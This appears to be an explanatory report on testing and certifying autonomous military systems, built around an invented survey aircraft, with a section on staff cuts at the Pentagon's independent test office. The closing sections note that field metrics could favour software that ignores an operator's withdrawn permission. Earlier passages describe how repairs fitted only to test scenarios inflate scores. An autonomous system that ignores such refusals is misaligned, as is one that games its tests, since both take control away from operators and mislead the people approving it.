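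Even this record is too short to support firm conclusions about deaths. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet's death rate is no higher, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death, or 395 million with one. The recorded miles also come from many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

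An average can also hide a specific failure. When a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane and hits nobody, the injury-crash rate doesn't change.

A new mission system can't have a record like this before people use it. The distance Waymo's cars covered equals about 2.3 million missions by the hypothetical aircraft. Ten such aircraft, each flying four missions a day, would need about 155 years to match it, and throughout that time the software would have to stay the same and no enemy could learn to jam it. Waymo also started without such a record. It first used safety drivers and opened its service one area at a time, and it built up most of its driverless miles while carrying passengers.

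## From test findings to the decision to field

A team testing a new system cannot wait for a record as long as Waymo's, so the official who approves the system always decides on incomplete evidence. The team can still properly address the failures it has found and recommend only the uses that the evidence supports.

### One finding, from failure to repair

In the simulated search for edge cases, the hypothetical survey aircraft flew on from the second site in a wind of 10.6 metres per second and landed with 20 seconds less fuel than its ten-minute reserve. An engineer first confirms that the failure recurs, then repeats the run on the aircraft's flight computer, in case the fault lies in the simulator's copy of the software.

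To find the cause, she varies the wind in steps of 0.1 metres per second. The aircraft wrongly flies on at every wind from 10.1 to 10.9, and correctly turns back at 11.0. Nothing in the physics changes at exactly 11, which suggests a rounding error. The logs confirm this. The program that estimates the wind sent 10.6, but the route planner received 10 because the message between them drops the decimals. In a wind of 10, the aircraft would have landed with just over ten minutes of fuel, so the planner's decision was correct for the wind value it received.

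The engineer also needs to know why nobody caught the fault earlier. The people who tested the planner by itself used only whole-number wind values, and the document describing the message didn't specify a number format. If the team corrects only the code, the next message may have the same fault.

The team then rates how much the fault matters. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability, a definition taken from the American military's safety standard. The severity rating should reflect the worst plausible result of the fault, which may be worse than what happened in the run. Here the worst case is a late start home from the third site in a headwind just below 12, which the planner treats as 11. The aircraft then lands about 43 seconds short of its reserve. The probability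 depends on exposure, meaning how often the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger the fault. The table compares the rounding error with two other invented findings, for a fleet that flies 40 missions a day.

| Finding | Worst plausible harm | Missions with the triggering conditions | Exposure of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner rounds the wind down | Less than a minute missing from a ten-minute reserve | 1 in 25 | Once or twice a day |
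| Aircraft enters closed airspace after the operator withdraws permission | Collision with another aircraft | 1 in 2,000 | About seven times a year |
| Picture files show the wrong time zone | A confused customer | All | 40 times a day |

The airspace fault is the rarest but the most urgent. Its exposure is also the most likely to change. If a new customer wants pictures of sites beside an airport, the conditions for the fault might arise on one mission in 50 instead of one in 2,000, and somebody has to notice that the old rating no longer applies.

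The engineer could hide the rounding error by raising the reserve to 11 minutes. The failed run would then pass, but every other program that reads the message would still get the wrong wind. Instead, she changes the message to carry decimals. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish verifying that the team has made the improvement from validating that it solves the problem. Here, verification confirms that the planner now receives 10.6, and validation confirms that the aircraft now turns back, which it might not do if the planner rounded the number again later.

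Retesting has to cover conditions and functions related to the fault. The engineer runs winds from 9 to 12 in steps of a tenth with four different amounts of fuel, a total of 124 runs that take about two hours. She tests the return from the third site because it uses the same wind estimate. She also looks for other messages that drop decimals. Rounding down is safe for the fuel remaining but dangerous for the time needed to get home. Finally, she runs some whole missions and a new search, because Stankiewicz's repair to his boat created a failure that the original cases could not reveal.

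The team then adds the failed run to the regression set, a collection of old cases it reruns after every software change to check that repaired faults have not come back. It should include a note explaining the case's purpose. Suppose the maker later fits a larger tank, and the aircraft reaches the second site with 70 minutes of fuel instead of 50. Flying on is now right in any wind from 9 to 12, so if the team updates the fuel figure, the case will pass whether or not the rounding error has returned. The team should therefore write "just too little fuel to reach the third site and keep the reserve" in the note, so that someone can recalculate the numbers.

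### Why a familiar test set loses value

A regression set is good at catching old faults, but its pass rate soon stops showing how well the aircraft will do on new missions. Suppose the invented aircraft fails 20 of 200 scenarios, and the developers repair all 20 failures so that it passes the whole set. If some repairs fit only one scenario, such as a special rule for a farm with a red roof, the aircraft might still fail 12 of 200 new scenarios, or 6%.

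Test results can overstate a system's success rate even if nobody writes a special rule for the test scenarios. Suppose the developers produce 20 versions of the software that each succeed on 90% of missions, and try each version on 100 scenarios. Some versions will score higher than others by chance, and if their failures are independent, the best score will be about 95% on average. A team that picks the best version and reports its score would therefore overstate its success rate by about five percentage points on average.

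Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers withhold the independent test set from developers, with the help of a "trusted agent" whom the testers and the programme manager appoint jointly. The test plan should define how the set will grow over time, which it has to do because withheld material becomes less independent as testers use it. When a tester tells the developers that the model confuses two particular farms, the pictures of those farms have in effect become training material. The tester should move them to the regression set and replace them with new ones.

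The manual's rule that the independent set must share no item with the other sets is necessary, but a set can meet it and still be useless as a test. Two pictures taken half a second apart on the same flight count as different items, yet a model trained on one will almost certainly recognise the other. For the invented aircraft, the testers should therefore reserve whole farms and whole flights for the independent set.

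### Growth curves

A programme manager also wants to know whether the repairs are making the system better, and when it will be good enough. DoD suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, much as engineers plot the reliability of hardware during development. One widely used curve, known as the Crow-AMSAA model, is

N(t) = λt^β,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures after t hours of testing. The constant λ sets the scale, and β shows the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate and the repairs are achieving nothing. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent.

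Suppose the data from the invented aircraft fit λ = 1 and β = 0.6. After 400 hours the curve gives 400^0.6, or about 36 failures. On average that is one every 11 hours, but the average includes the early software. The current rate is the slope of the curve,

λβt^(β − 1) = 0.6 × 400^(−0.4) ≈ 0.055 failures per hour,

which is one failure in about 18 hours, or roughly one in 21 full missions.

The curve also predicts that the programme would need about 4,900 hours of testing and repair in total to reach one failure in 50 hours, over 12 times what it has done. But with only 36 failures, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.1, so values of 0.5 and 0.7 are both plausible. The total would be about 2,100 hours if β is 0.5 and about 19,000 if it is 0.7. A manager who sees only the 4,900-hour estimate could easily promise a date that the data don't support.

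The guidebook warns that most such models ignore changes in the environment, which can make the curve badly misleading. Suppose nobody changes the invented aircraft's software. It fails once every 50 hours in ordinary flying and once every five hours under jamming. Half of the first 100 hours are under jamming, and the aircraft fails 11 times. The jamming equipment then goes to another programme, and only a tenth of the next 300 hours are under jamming. The aircraft fails about 11 more times. A curve through these two points has a β of 0.51, which looks like rapid improvement, although the aircraft is as likely to fail under jamming as it was on the first day.

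If the team instead starts with easy flights and moves on to hard ones, as a sensible live programme does, the same unchanged software gives a β of about 1.6 and appears to be getting much worse. The team should plot a separate curve for each kind of condition, or keep the mix the same in every period. It should also leave out runs from an automated search, because a better search finds more failures in the same software.

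Even a well-made curve describes a system that keeps changing, so the evidence for approving a particular version should come mainly from tests of that version. The curve is still useful for planning and for noticing that repairs have stopped helping.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, the top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The developers divide this into smaller claims, gather evidence for each, and submit the whole argument for review and acceptance.

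The top claim for the invented aircraft might be that it can photograph the requested sites by day, over open farmland and in winds below 8 metres per second, without unacceptable risk to anyone. All results in this table are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It lands with at least ten minutes of fuel | 124 simulated runs after the rounding repair; 59 flights without a failure | No flight in wind above 8 m/s |
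| It stays out of closed airspace | 30 flights without a breach, with closures known before take-off | Two breaches in 60 simulated runs in which the operator withdrew permission |
| It photographs the right site | 992 of 1,000 withheld pictures identified correctly | All eight errors involved similar farms in low sun |
| It gets home if the satellite signal fails | 12 of 12 flights home by camera | No flight above cloud |

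The last column is the most useful for the person who has to sign. Without it, the document only lists successes, which any programme can produce. Twelve clean flights out of 12, for example, still leave room for a failure rate of up to 22%. Each piece of evidence should also include the software version and test conditions, so that a reviewer can check whether the 59 flights used the version that will enter service.

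Kapusta and colleagues argue that a single case can expose problems that specialists miss when they work separately. One team might show that the invented aircraft obeys every valid permission, and another that nobody can read its encrypted radio messages. Both teams would approve the aircraft, but an attacker might record yesterday's permission and play it back without being able to read it. A reviewer who asked what the claim about closed airspace depends on would find this gap between the two teams' work.

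The framework sets no acceptable level of risk or performance, prescribes no method of assessment, and assigns no roles. Developers have to set the criteria themselves, with guidance from their own organisation. This makes the framework easy to adapt to any programme, but it also means that developers can follow every step and still produce a weak case. Someone outside the development team should therefore try to refute the argument before anyone accepts it.

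### Approving one task at a time

The doubts in the assurance case affect some uses of the aircraft more than others, so a single yes-or-no decision would waste much of the evidence. DoD recommends task-based certification, which judges whether a system can carry out the tasks its mission requires instead of checking off individual requirements. Just as a student pilot may fly alone by day before flying at night, a system can enter limited service for some tasks while the team withholds certification for others until the system has shown it can be trusted with them.

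| Task of the invented aircraft | Decision | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph an isolated site by day | Approve | No extra limit |
| Fly home and land | Approve with limits | Forecast wind below 8 m/s for the whole mission |
| Photograph a site with a similar building nearby | Approve with limits | Sun at least 25 degrees up; operator checks the picture before accepting it |
| Cross closed airspace with permission | Withhold | Two breaches after withdrawn permission; planner must route around all closures |
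| Work where jamming is likely | Withhold | Too few flights home by camera, and none above cloud |

Every mission ends with a flight home, so the wind limit in the table's second row also applies to the task in the first. If the wind in the customer's region exceeds 8 metres per second one day in four, that limit grounds the aircraft for a quarter of the year. The table therefore also shows which tests to do next. A few weeks of flying in stronger wind would help this customer more than further work on closed airspace.

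The bottom row needs particular care because the operator controls whether to ask for a photograph, but not whether an opponent jams the signal. Withholding approval for jammed areas makes the aircraft less likely to encounter jamming but doesn't rule it out, so the aircraft still needs a tested way to return home if it is jammed unexpectedly.

The comparison with human pilots also offers limited reassurance. A pilot who learns to fly at night can still land by day, but a software update that adds one skill can damage another. A pilot's licence for one task is also some evidence of general good sense, and even a pilot with no training for flooded runways would not land on one. For software, passing a test on one task is much weaker evidence of how it will handle another.

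DoD lists other drawbacks. Realistic scenarios take time and money, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective. The guidebook also advises letting certification standards evolve as the technology improves. This is sensible if the standards become stricter or more relevant, but a programme in trouble could use it to justify lowering them. The team should record the date and reason for every change to a standard, and say which earlier approvals would not have been granted under the new version.

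### Limits that people can enforce

A decision to "approve with limits" needs limits that can be enforced. An instruction to fly the invented aircraft "in light winds with an experienced operator" leaves someone who may be in a hurry to judge what counts as light and experienced. An enforceable limit has a number, a way to measure it, and a set response when it is exceeded. The control station could refuse to start a mission if the forecast wind reaches 8 metres per second, and the aircraft could return home if it measures that much in flight. The station could also check that the operator has flown at least ten missions in the last 60 days.

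The aircraft must still be able to measure the wind when the limit matters, but jamming stops the invented aircraft from doing so. The team could therefore tell it to assume the highest forecast wind whenever it loses the satellite signal. The limit also needs a margin, because the wind can keep rising during the flight home.

Testers should try to break each limit as they would any other safety feature. They can request a mission with a forecast of 9 metres per second, enter a false forecast, or change the units to knots. If a commander may override the limit in an emergency, the system should record who did so and why. A limit that users override every week is probably too strict or is hurting the mission, and the team should find out which before people start to ignore other limits.

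### Events that reopen the decision

An approval holds only for the system and conditions the team examined. Kapusta and colleagues call for a new assessment at regular intervals, after any major change, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to include in the plan for sustaining the system the criteria that will trigger more operational testing after fielding. It also requires testers to support ways of detecting "data drift", a gradual change in the inputs a learned model receives.

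For the invented aircraft, some triggers are obvious, such as a new camera, a new software release or a customer in a snowy region. Others need a numerical threshold. Suppose the safety monitor overrode the autonomy on two of 100 test flights. If it does so on six of the next 100, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because six or more would occur less than 2% of the time at the old rate. The team should set the threshold before the aircraft enters service, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the overrides away.

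The manual also calls for the ability to go back to an earlier software version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. If the fleet has received new cameras since the last release, the old software may never have run with them. The team therefore has to keep at least one earlier version working with the current equipment and rerun the regression set on it.

### Who checks the evidence

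A programme's own staff want the system to succeed, and usually have a schedule to keep. In 1983, Congress created an independent check for major American weapons, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces DOT&E's origin to scandals over poor testing, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and a failed anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

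On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Military Times (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and reported that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. Posts for cyber assessment fell from ten to five and then rose to nine, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five.

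Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that only 82 civilians were working there before the order, along with 12 military staff. The reduction to 30 civilians was about 63% measured from those 82, compared with 76% measured from the authorised posts.

The list of programmes it oversees also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. In the three years before that, it had ranged from 237 to 266. The staff cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing, merged or were cancelled, and others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two in 2024 to nearly six after the cut, then fell to just under four after the partial recovery.

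Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Military Times adds that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and false signals, so the shortage is directly relevant to autonomous systems. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but it also reported a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It identified no case of this, which is weak reassurance because a smaller office is less likely to document shortfalls. Much of the evidence, however, comes from staff describing cuts to their own office.

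Fast-track programmes receive the least attention. The office oversaw 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's middle-tier route, which fields equipment sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO asked whether Congress should bring the route explicitly within the office's remit.

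The public can now see less of the office's work too. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The newest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), had been out for only a few months. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

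The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for new reports, since a list of unrepaired faults is useful to an enemy and AI makes such lists easier to compile, but it is a poor reason to remove old reports that anyone could have copied. POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone with the direct links could still get the files from the website on 17 August, and it has published its own copies. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that Congress has used them to decide on funding. Members of Congress can still get the findings, but outside engineers can no longer learn from another programme's failures, and voters cannot check whether anyone acted on the findings.

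GAO's October 2026 review of ten AI projects found weaknesses at the project level. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally. A team that has looked for risks and found some may be better prepared than one that has found none. It is more concerning that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, the person who approved a system will not learn of events that should reopen the approval.

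The Pentagon office that should help such teams is itself short of staff. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office's responsible-AI division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to share lessons between components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

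### The case for speed

Hegseth defended the change in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase falls short or wastes money, while operational risk is the risk to the people who have to fight, including those who lack equipment because it is still in testing.

This argument should be taken seriously because delay can lead to deaths. Suppose crewed aircraft now do the invented aircraft's work over dangerous ground, and lose a crew once in 10,000 missions. At 40 missions a day, another year of testing means 14,600 more crewed missions and, on average, one or two more lost crews. Testers should ask for that year only if they expect it to prevent at least as much harm. Early results can also become obsolete during long testing if an opponent changes jamming methods every few months.

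But extra acquisition risk lowers operational risk only if somebody finds the faults before they do much damage. If the Pentagon buys the invented aircraft early and discovers within a month that it cannot fly home above cloud, it has wasted some money but can restrict the aircraft's use. If nobody discovers the fault, the aircraft crashes on a mission that its commander thought was safe, and the acquisition risk has become operational risk. Moving faster therefore increases the need for people who can recognise faults quickly, so the cuts to the test office are hard to reconcile with the policy they are supposed to serve.

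Independent testing doesn't have to be slow. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchase, testing in short rounds, using digital twins (computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system) and collecting users' opinions throughout. These measures would speed up testing without weakening it, so they are a better way to save time than making testers less independent. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, it had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026.

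### What exercises and combat can reveal

Under Project Agincourt, the plan to bring the Pentagon's drone programmes under one command, "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," its leaders wrote in a letter on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. The command's powers are also unsettled. The project's leaders plan to discuss them with Congress by the end of December, and Vincent reports that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passes no new law.

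Exercises reveal how equipment fits into a unit's work but are poor at measuring failure rates, as the Army's experiment in the Mojave Desert showed. More recently, in Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, soldiers used small drones, autonomous trucks and robots on one problem, getting through obstacles. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that soldiers and companies collected feedback for future equipment. Such exercises can show that two machines get in each other's way, but safety rules exclude the most dangerous conditions.

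Controlled studies have the opposite weakness. The same article describes an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles against human opponents for two weeks. The soldiers reported a stable workload as missions became more complex. The researchers could compare conditions and measure the effect, which few exercises allow. But the study covered one formation in a simulator, so it cannot show that a brigade could fight this way.

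Competitions let a buyer compare several products on the same task, and can quickly show that an expensive one is no better than a cheap one. The winner's score overstates how good it is because the highest score is partly luck, just as the best of 20 equally good software versions scores 95% instead of 90%. The buyer should therefore test the winner again on new scenarios before relying on its score. Companies will also design for whatever the judges measure. If that is photographs per hour, they will spend little effort on how the aircraft behaves when the operator refuses permission.

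Combat is the only test with a real enemy, and no range can fully replace it. A jamming method that nobody predicted will appear there first. But it is hard to find the causes of failures in combat. If the invented aircraft fails to return from 20 of 200 combat missions, the enemy may have shot it down or jammed it, or it may have run out of fuel without any enemy action. The logs that could show the cause are usually in the wreck. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions will probably not appear in those 200, and if it does, people will tend to blame the enemy. The first units to use the system are also exposed to any faults that testing would have found.

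Combat results are least reliable as evidence of whether a system obeys when it is refused permission to act. An aircraft that cuts through closed airspace gets home sooner and uses less fuel, so it will look better than one that obeys, until it meets another aircraft there. If the Pentagon uses success in the field to decide which systems to buy in large numbers, it could favour software that ignores refusals. To prevent this, units would have to record breaches as carefully as completed missions, and someone outside the programme would need access to those records and the authority to withdraw an approval.
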